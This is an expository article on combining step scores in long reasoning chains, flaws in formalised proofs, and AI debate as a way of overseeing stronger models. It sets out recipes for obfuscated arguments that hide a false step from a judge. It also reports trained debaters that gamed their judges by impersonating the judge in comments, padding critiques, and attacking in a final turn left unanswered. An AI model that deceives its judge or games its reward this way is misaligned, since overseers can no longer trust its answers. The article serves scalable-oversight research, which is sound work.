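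MAKER had advantages that an ordinary argument lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, the puzzle divides naturally into small moves, and a computer can immediately check whether two answers agree. Someone arguing about the causes of a war must first work out what the steps are, and three people voting on a step may all make the same error because they relied on the same mistaken textbook.

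### Scoring a solution from its steps

Researchers often have a model write many solutions to a mathematics problem and want to pick the best one. One way is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score every step. They must then combine the step scores into one score for the solution, which lets them directly compare rival rules for scoring a chain.

Much of this work follows Lightman and colleagues, who in 2023 trained such a model on people's judgments of individual steps. They compared the product of the step scores with the minimum and got similar results, as *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports. Later researchers added the score of the last step alone, and some use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The choice can matter, as three invented solutions show:

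| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps at 0.8 | **0.512** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 steps at 0.93 | 0.484 | **0.93** | 0.93 | **0.93** |
| 9 steps at 0.99, one in the middle at 0.5 | 0.457 | 0.5 | **0.99** | 0.925 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the short solution higher, although each of its steps is worse than any step in the second solution. Using only the last step's score ranks the solution with a large gap in the middle higher.

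Using only the last step's score can make sense, depending on what the scores mean. To avoid paying people to label steps, many researchers have a model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A score learned from these counts estimates the chance of eventual success from that step. The final score therefore already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubts repeatedly. If successive scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, the best estimate of the chance of success is 0.95, whereas the product is about 0.32.

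Experiments support this reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that for models trained on such counts, choosing answers by the last step's score found correct ones significantly more often than using the product or the minimum of the step scores. For models trained on judgments of each step by people or by another language model, the product and the minimum worked better than the last step's score.

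Where researchers give figures, the gaps are small. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last step with the product for choosing among eight solutions, with these average accuracies over three sets of problems:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 42.1% |

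The last step is ahead by at most one percentage point, and the product did better on some of the individual sets.

Other comparisons favour other rules. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, the geometric mean was best or nearly best of five rules. The alternatives included the share of steps rated correct and a score that rewards unbroken runs of correct steps. *SCAN* (2025) gets better results by adding the minimum scores of all solutions that reach the same answer than by choosing the solution with the highest minimum, so agreement between separate solutions counts as support for the answer.

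Papers still differ in how they combine the scores of individual steps into one score for the whole chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in using the product of the step scores for models that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that give other kinds of score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only the last step's score.

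These experiments test only whether a rule puts the correct solution first among several attempts at one problem, so a judge can't use them to decide whether the ten-step argument deserves 0.349 or 0.9. The geometric mean can rank solutions well even though it gives ten steps at 0.9 the same score as a hundred. To test whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, researchers would have to group solutions by score and count how many in each group are correct.

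### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Mathematical proofs are the longest chains of reasoning people have written. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and one theorem lists all of them. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

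If each page independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being free of error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in three million. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete, computer-checked version of the proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote its 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems Axiom found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

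The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. The proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Although a step the published proof needed was false, both the Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification theorem are true, and Axiom proved the former by another route.

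The product rule correctly predicted that a proof of this length would contain errors, but it would have badly underestimated the theorem's chance of being true. The chance that the conclusion holds even though a step fails, t in the earlier formula, must have been high. Mathematicians often have other reasons to believe a lemma before they finish proving it, and a broken argument for a true statement can usually be replaced.

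One theorem can't show how often this happens, and some repairs are enormous. The Chinese newspaper article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) mentions an earlier gap in the classification that took mathematicians more than 20 years and 1,220 pages to fill. Other mistakes are fatal, and three of the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

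The same article describes a project at Tsinghua University to formalise part of the classification. The proof of one theorem involves 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements has 458 levels. If each statement independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, 458 statements would all be right with probability 0.63, but all 30,298 would be right less than once in a trillion attempts. Measuring a proof by its longest chain therefore badly underestimates the number of places where it can fail.

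### What the computer does not check

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, verified every logical step in Axiom's version. This removes nearly all doubt about the steps, however many there are. A little doubt remains because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

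A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample.

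An accompanying proof may also establish less than the paper claims. Buzzard counts around 38 of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. If each line independently had a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the probability that all are right would be 0.57. This estimate is too low, because a mistaken definition would often make the theorem false, and Lean would then have rejected the proof. Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the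 strongest evidence that the statement is correct. But a mistake that turned the statement into a different true theorem would pass every check, and only a reader who knows the groups could catch it.

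## Debate arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Arguments in ordinary language have no equivalent of Lean, which checks every step of a proof, so AI debate relies on an opponent to find the false step. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on experiments in which people played the AI debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally able opponent could not locate.

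### Physics questions for judges who know little physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the early debate experiments from 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays very nearly the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

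Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test because many of the judges they recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

Free-form debates worked badly, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore added structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and the judge's ruling on the last point decided the whole debate. In a later version, a debater had to give up a small part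 of their score to choose the next topic, and could expect to win it back only if they knew where the flaw was.

Ambiguity also caused problems. In a debate about a melting iceberg, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one round and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has to answer without seeing how its answer will be used, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Human debaters can't be copied, so they approximated this by going back and replaying rounds.

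These rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes had a different problem when she argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that they squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the other side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She argued from it that one pipe has higher pressure and so squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step failed. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

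### A recipe for burying a mistake

Barnes and Christiano devised a method for producing this kind of flawed argument deliberately. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

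Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a factory made a profit last year. They argue that the factory's exports grew, and that if exports grew, the factory must have made a profit. The first claim is false if exports fell, and the second is false if they grew. An opponent who has seen the factory's bank balance knows that it lost money but not whether its exports grew, so they can't tell which claim to attack.

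The dishonest debater splits whichever half the opponent attacks in the same way. If the opponent guesses wrong even once, the debater is defending something true from then on, sometimes with the help of a false claim that went unchallenged. In the factory example, if exports fell but the opponent attacks the inference, the debater can assume that exports grew. An opponent who guesses right every time will corner the debater, but if each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of ten right guesses in a row is about one in a thousand.

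As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could make an argument with a hard-to-locate flaw for every physics question they were studying. Their three examples involve an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits in each argument, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than to look at every claim.

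### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find, but quick tests can show that it is not prime. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says a test has shown that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger.

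*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a debate in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors of a number into many intervals and claims that each one is empty. One or two of these claims are false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which half of a range contained a factor could keep halving the range until they found it. With 1,000 intervals, an opponent who picks one at random has at most a 1 in 500 chance of hitting a false claim.

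The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side by saying that the proof of the test's reliability must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If the opponent finds no mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is hardly evidence that it is prime. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because they saw no similar sign that a judge should distrust them.

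### One false claim among 1,024

They also give a construction in formal logic that shows how thinly a debater can spread an error. In this kind of logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true and offers two claims:

- A
- A implies F

If both were true, F would be true. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on A. To defend A, the debater picks another statement, B, with a 50 percent chance of being true, and again offers two claims:

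- B implies A
- (B implies A) implies A

A debater can split a claim A into two claims, "B implies A" and "A or B". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, only "B implies A" is false when B is true, and only "A or B" is false when B is false. The debater can split any other claim, such as "A implies F", in the same way.

Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of leaves, and exactly one of them is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and each has a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999, of being true.

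| Rounds of splitting | Leaves | Least certain leaf | Product, as if independent | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.969 | 0.362 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 0 |

The weakest-link rule does worst here, since its score approaches 1 as the debater keeps splitting. The product is also far too high, because it treats the leaves as independent. If 1,024 leaves each had an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, there would be one false leaf on average, but sometimes there would be several, and 36.8 percent of the time there would be none. In this construction there is always exactly one false leaf, as in a lottery with 1,024 tickets and one winner.

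The doubts about the leaves add up to exactly 1 no matter how many times the debater splits the argument, so subtracting their sum from 1 correctly gives zero. But an honest argument with 1,024 leaves that each seemed 99.9 percent likely would also get zero.

The chain rule also gives the right answer, but only to someone who knows that F is false. That person would give the first leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024, the next 1,022/1,023 if the first is true, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0. The product is zero, though the individual probabilities stay high until near the end. Even after 1,000 leaves have proved true, the next has a probability of 23/24, or about 96 percent.

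Barnes and Christiano's rules let debaters make each estimate conditional on the earlier answers, so an honest debater can consistently give A 50 percent and "A implies F" zero percent if A is true. This doesn't show the judge who is right, because the honest debater bases those estimates on already knowing that F is false, and the debate is about whether F is true.

These leaves are easy to tell apart from ordinary reasoning, since the longest of the 1,024 repeats F 512 times. The construction proves that an argument can be certain to fail while each of its leaves is almost certain to be true. It doesn't establish whether a debater can disguise such an argument as a normal one. The evidence on that question comes from the physics debates.

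### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge who checks a step of an obfuscated argument will almost always find it correct, as they would with any step of an honest argument. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake but can't say where.

Suppose a judge thinks an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be entirely true or to contain exactly one false leaf. Checking one random leaf and finding it true raises the judge's confidence in the argument from 50 percent to 50.02 percent. Checking 100 different leaves and finding them all true raises it to 52.6 percent, and checking half of them raises it to 67 percent.

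The judge can't reject all long arguments in which every claim has to be right, because honest debaters need them too. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano drew as a tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. If the judge had ruled on one of those claims, the honest debater would probably have lost and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument.

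In the tree with around 30 claims, the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. If a finished tree had 30 independent leaves, each with a 96 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only a 0.29 probability of holding. The judge therefore has to settle a four-point difference to tell whether the argument is nearly certain or probably fails.

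Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident of a leaf to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. The threshold is so high because of their scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. They chose it because counting wins would encourage debaters to overstate their confidence. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 percent, the dishonest one says 96 percent, and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The honest debater then has the better expected score only if the judge is more than about 98.9 percent sure of the leaf. If the dishonest debater says 99 percent instead, the judge has to be more than 99.6 percent sure, and few people can judge an unfamiliar claim about buoyancy that precisely.

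An honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson can't check, and so has to construct a longer argument for the judge. The judge therefore can't reliably spot an obfuscated argument by noticing that it isn't how the debater reached the answer. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write an argument of reasonable length that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

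The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would be able to find a flaw if there were one, as in the RSA example. This doesn't help if the claim is false, if the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or if the debater knows it only from long experience with similar problems. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws.

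### How hard such arguments are to build

There is little evidence that people can write such arguments in practice. In a podcast interview, Barnes said that the researchers "haven't robustly experimentally shown" it (Filan, 2021). They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. They gave no figures for how often judges were fooled or other experts failed to find the flaw. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was that nobody had done so systematically.

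Barnes also suggested that how well a debater can hide a flaw might depend on the subject. In mechanics, she might notice that an argument was suspiciously complicated when a simpler one about energy should exist, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge's ignorance of the subject may therefore matter as much as the debater's skill.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the dishonest debater has to spread the error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and the debaters may be able to tell when it is. The reply was that weak versions of the problem are probably common, for example when someone asks for the best of many options and a debater offers the best one found so far. In most such cases, giving the opponent more time to search would expose a better option. With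 RSA-2048, extra time doesn't help until the opponent finds a factor.

Barnes returned to the question in 2025, after *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed having the opponent estimate probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw. She thought it plausible that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In the terms used earlier, they may have built chains when convergent support was available.

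She had not dismissed the problem, and thought it was easy to find cases where no compact, robust argument exists. Her example, from Christiano, was a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations. The model may interpret a sentence correctly, but the evidence for its interpretation is spread across all the text it was trained on. She also saw some hope in rules that could identify when debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, and she thought this distinguished the proof of the primality test from the claims about factors.

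### Experiments since 2020

Later debate experiments have had more participants and better statistics, but they have mostly used questions that don't require long arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after questioning a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

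The researchers examined the debates that judges got wrong, allowing for more than one cause in each. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument. Only 4 percent were hard to follow even for an attentive judge. That low figure is encouraging, but the debates averaged only 2.7 rounds and debaters could settle many points by quoting the story word for word, so there was little room to hide an error among 30 claims. Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

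Irving agreed in 2025 that follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and said he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets to look for them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues for collections of flawed solutions with the errors marked, and suggests that obfuscated arguments may become more of a problem as questions get harder. Such a collection can test whether a debater finds an error that somebody has already located. Obfuscated arguments are harder to collect, because an argument may no longer be obfuscated once an expert can mark its error.

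Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, ran experiments in 2026 with much stronger AI systems. One model solved a problem in programming, logic or mathematics, a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In five of eight combinations of models and subjects, the judge did better with the critic than when it heard only from the first model, mainly because it rejected more wrong solutions. The critic could often give a concrete reason, such as a test case that broke a program.

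A critic can find those errors. When the critic was wrong, the judges did much worse. For one pair of models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of the gap arises because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. Such a judge would probably accept a false argument whenever the critic failed to find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues have not yet tested the method on less clear-cut tasks, such as designing experiments, where they expect arguments to split into messier parts.

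## Simple ways to score an argument no one has refuted

When neither debater can point to a false step, the judge still has to score the argument. Several rules can do this without requiring a new kind of debate, but each one changes how debaters argue, because an AI system in training learns to make whatever arguments win. A rule that works on arguments people wrote in good faith may fail once debaters have practised against it.

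### Accepting whatever survives

The simplest rule is to accept any argument in which the opponent can't show a flaw. Barnes and colleagues used it in 2019 and found that it rewards arguments too large for anyone to search. In one of their examples, two debaters know that a warehouse holds exactly 1,000,000 bolts in 1,024 crates. They can count one crate but can only estimate larger groups. The dishonest debater claims there are 1,000,008 bolts, divides the crates in half, and gives a total for each half that includes about half of the excess. The honest debater knows that the two totals add up to too much, but can't estimate precisely enough to tell which one to attack. After ten splits, the debate reaches a single crate. If the eight extra bolts have ended up in eight different crates, an honest debater who guessed at every split has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one of them.

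An opponent's silence is still evidence. How strong it is depends on d, the chance that the opponent would have exposed a flaw if there was one. Suppose opponents never manage to refute a true step. If all ten steps of the ten-step argument hold with probability 0.349 before the debate, then after an unsuccessful search for flaws the probability is

0.349 / (0.349 + 0.651 × (1 − d)).

This is 0.84 if d is 0.9, 0.52 if d is 0.5, and stays at 0.349 if d is zero. Accepting every argument that survives amounts to assuming that d is 1, but a dishonest debater will choose arguments that make d as small as possible.

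Barnes and colleagues had trouble telling judges what to infer from a missing objection. Debaters decide whether to object partly by predicting how the judge will react, but how the judge should react depends on how debaters make that decision. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains from raising any objection that improves those odds, even a poor one.

### Splitting claims to raise or lower a score

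Under the weakest-link rule, splitting a doubtful claim into smaller steps raises its score. A dishonest debater can use this to beat an honest one who defends a claim with a probability of 0.8 in a single step. The honest debater then has to split claims too, so arguments on both sides grow until every leaf looks safe and the scores no longer separate good arguments from bad ones. In the extreme case of the 1,024-leaf construction, a claim that is certainly false scores 0.999.

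Multiplying conditional probabilities removes this reward if the judge's estimates are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. If two subclaims together guarantee a claim, they can't be jointly more probable than the claim. If they are together equivalent to the claim, the product equals the claim's probability, so a claim at 0.5 stays at 0.5 however many times the debater splits it.

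Real judges can easily give incoherent probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 5 percent, then reads 1,024 leaves that would guarantee the claim if all were true, and rates each one 99.9 percent likely, given the ones before. Those ratings multiply to about 0.36, so the claim should be at least 36 percent likely, which contradicts the 5 percent. At least one of the estimates has to change, but the judge can't tell which from the product rule, and a dishonest debater will urge the judge to trust the leaves.

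Honest debaters can lose under this rule because the judge is cautious. If the judge never gives a leaf a probability above 99 percent, the highest possible score first falls below one half at 69 leaves, where it is 0.4998. The judge would then rate a fully correct 69-leaf argument as slightly more likely to fail than to hold. With a ceiling of 99.9 percent, this happens at 693 leaves. Honest debaters would learn to combine small leaves into large ones, which are harder to judge, and their opponents would learn to demand more detail.

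### Checking leaves at random

A judge with limited time could check a random sample of leaves and reject the argument if any leaf in the sample is false. Suppose the argument has 1,024 leaves and exactly one is false. A judge who checks n different leaves finds the false one with probability n/1,024, so a 95 percent chance of finding it requires checking at least 973 leaves.

If 5 percent of the leaves are false, each check has a 95 percent chance of missing them. The chance that n checks all miss is about 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 59. So 59 checks are enough for an argument of any length, even one with a million leaves. With only 1,024 leaves, slightly fewer checks are needed, because the judge doesn't check any leaf twice.

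| False leaves among 1,024 | Different leaves to check for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 973 |
| 2 | 795 |
| 10 | 264 |
| 51 (about 5 percent) | 57 |

Sampling therefore works for a robust argument, which fails only if many of its leaves are false. In the earlier example of a majority among 99 papers, a claim supported by 66 papers fails only if at least 17 of them are wrong. In that case, checking ten of the 66 at random would find a wrong one more than 95 percent of the time. If only 50 papers support the claim, it fails if even one is wrong, and the judge would have to check 48 of the 50 to have the same chance of finding that one.

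Rejecting an argument at the first false leaf would be too strict for robust arguments. An honest argument might have 5 percent of its leaves wrong and still reach a true conclusion, but a judge who checked 59 leaves would probably find a false one and reject it. The judge should instead use the sample to estimate how many leaves are false, then consider whether the conclusion could still hold with that many errors. This would give honest debaters a reason to include extra support, but a dishonest debater could still present a fragile argument with one error.

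Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check nearly every leaf hardly needs a debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and an AI trained to imitate a human judge could check them for flaws. The AI would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly rejected one true leaf in 1,000, it would reject at least one leaf in 64 percent of flawless arguments with 1,024 leaves.

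### Paying debaters for accurate probabilities

Debaters sometimes agree that a claim is probably true and disagree only about how probable it is. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest answer is 98 percent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. Barnes and Christiano didn't count wins because the dishonest debater would win 98 times in 100 if the win went to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome.

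They used a proper scoring rule instead, which pays debaters the most, on average, for stating the probability they actually believe. A logarithmic rule, for instance, pays ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, where q is the stated probability. A debater who believes the claim has probability p expects to receive

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q equals p.

Over 100 claims like the one in the example, the honest debater finishes 8.6 ahead. The dishonest debater scores about 0.02 better on each of the 98 true claims, a total of 2.0, but 5.3 worse on each of the two false ones, a total of 10.6.

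The honest debater's advantage is much smaller when only one of an argument's 1,024 leaves is false. Suppose the honest debater gives every leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024, the dishonest one gives 99.99 percent, and the judge rules on a random leaf. The honest debater's average lead is only about 0.0013 per debate, compared with 0.086 in the previous example. This lead comes entirely from the one debate in 1,024 that reaches the false leaf, since the honest debater scores slightly worse in all the others. Training might need many thousands of debates to pick up such a weak signal.

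The rules also make each estimate conditional on earlier answers. Without this, an honest debater in the factory example might give each of the two subclaims 50 percent, and multiplying those estimates would give a 25 percent chance that both are true, even though they can't both be true. Conditioning brings the product to zero, but to score the second estimate, the judge still has to decide whether the factory made a profit.

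A proper scoring rule also scores debaters by the judge's rulings, which may be wrong. If a judge accepts a certain kind of false leaf 99 percent of the time, a debater gets the highest expected score by giving that leaf a probability of 99 percent.

### Writing out the whole argument

In a debate that splits claims step by step, the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) instead proposes a debate in which one debater writes out every step. The opponent then names one step as wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

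A liar gains little here by hiding one false leaf among 1,024, because the opponent can read all 1,024 and the judge still reads only one. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors would have to write out a search too long for any computer to finish, while the honest debater could write out a much shorter test showing that it has some. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits the 2024 method with avoiding obfuscated arguments by removing recursion, the repeated splitting of claims into subclaims.

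The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human rulings stays constant however large T is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits a judge has to read when the argument is a computation on ones and zeros. The opponent uses log₂ s bits to point to one of s operations, and the judge reads three more bits for that operation's two inputs and its output. The total is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for about a million.

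Human judgements are less clear-cut, because people disagree. In an example from the 2024 paper, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether a study is too flawed to include. The first debater estimates what fraction of people would call it flawed, say three-quarters. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge polls human raters, and the first debater wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

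This only works if the argument tolerates small errors in such estimates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require a number K such that, if no estimate is off by more than a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd or even fails it, since changing one answer reverses the result. Robust and fragile arguments differ in the same way, so writing everything out doesn't remove the difference when the judgements are uncertain.

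The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol, one dispute would take about 20 million answers even if K were 1. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is still too large to be practical. The theorem also guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning, though repeating the debate can raise that chance.

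*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains a further problem caused by length. An AI may reach an answer through learned shortcuts that people can't check. If it takes a million steps and each needs a million simpler steps to explain, the full written argument has a trillion steps. The debater could instead write out only the AI's million steps and expand whichever one the opponent disputes, which would take about two million steps in all. But the opponent may know that one of the AI's steps is wrong without knowing which, so the argument is obfuscated again.

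When a reader suggested in 2020 that debaters should write out their arguments in advance, Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. Writing arguments out would limit debate to questions whose answers can be supported by arguments short enough to write down in terms a judge can understand, though she and Christiano had hoped to handle arguments far longer than any debater could write.

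### How trained debaters responded in 2026

AI debaters can adapt to the rule used to score them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind model learned to play both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked the answers. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the known answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them.

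Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions. A concession from the trained critic would therefore be strong evidence for a solution, but an objection would be only weak evidence against it. Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques longer than a set limit of 50 to 150 words, though this could cut short the explanation of a subtle error.

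In its summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team defends having a critic argue against correct answers. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. The team can tolerate a dishonest critic if the solver improves, because it plans to keep only the solver's first answer when people use the trained model. A judge deciding whether one particular argument is sound can't tolerate a dishonest critic as easily.

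In another experiment from the project, the researchers made a solver without a critic write its solutions in numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than it did without numbered steps, then fell quickly. The researchers also used the correct answers to train critics, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but progressed slowly when their reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. So even a debater who knows that an argument is wrong may fail to persuade the judge.

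A similar experiment, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work, had less reassuring results in July 2026. The solver's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In debates where it spoke twice, the critic learned to call a solution correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. If a judge can't tell a real refutation from a fake one, accepting only unrefuted arguments will penalise honest debaters as well as dishonest ones.

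In May 2026, a former school debater who had seen a presentation of that project proposed remedies in a forum post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. In American policy debate, speakers can't introduce new arguments in their final speeches, and the side defending the proposal speaks last. A ban on late arguments would also make a critic's silence more informative, because the critic would have to raise any objection while the other side could still answer it.

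Commenters with debating experience doubted that human formats had much more to offer. One, who now researches AI debate, said that the most competitive formats had become games with hardly any rules, which laypeople struggle to recognise. This commenter also pointed out that human debaters present their whole case in their opening speeches, which brings back the limit on length, and suggested having both sides speak simultaneously, or letting a debater give up some reward for another round, as in Barnes and Christiano's rules.

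Extra rounds may add little on problems where one good objection is enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques for 28 problems and favouring the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring the judge's preferred solutions lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but favouring the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain.

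Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that removing rebuttals did not measurably change how well judges classified solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of their five pairings of debaters and judges, the critic helped judges accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and having one made judges much less likely to check the solution themselves.

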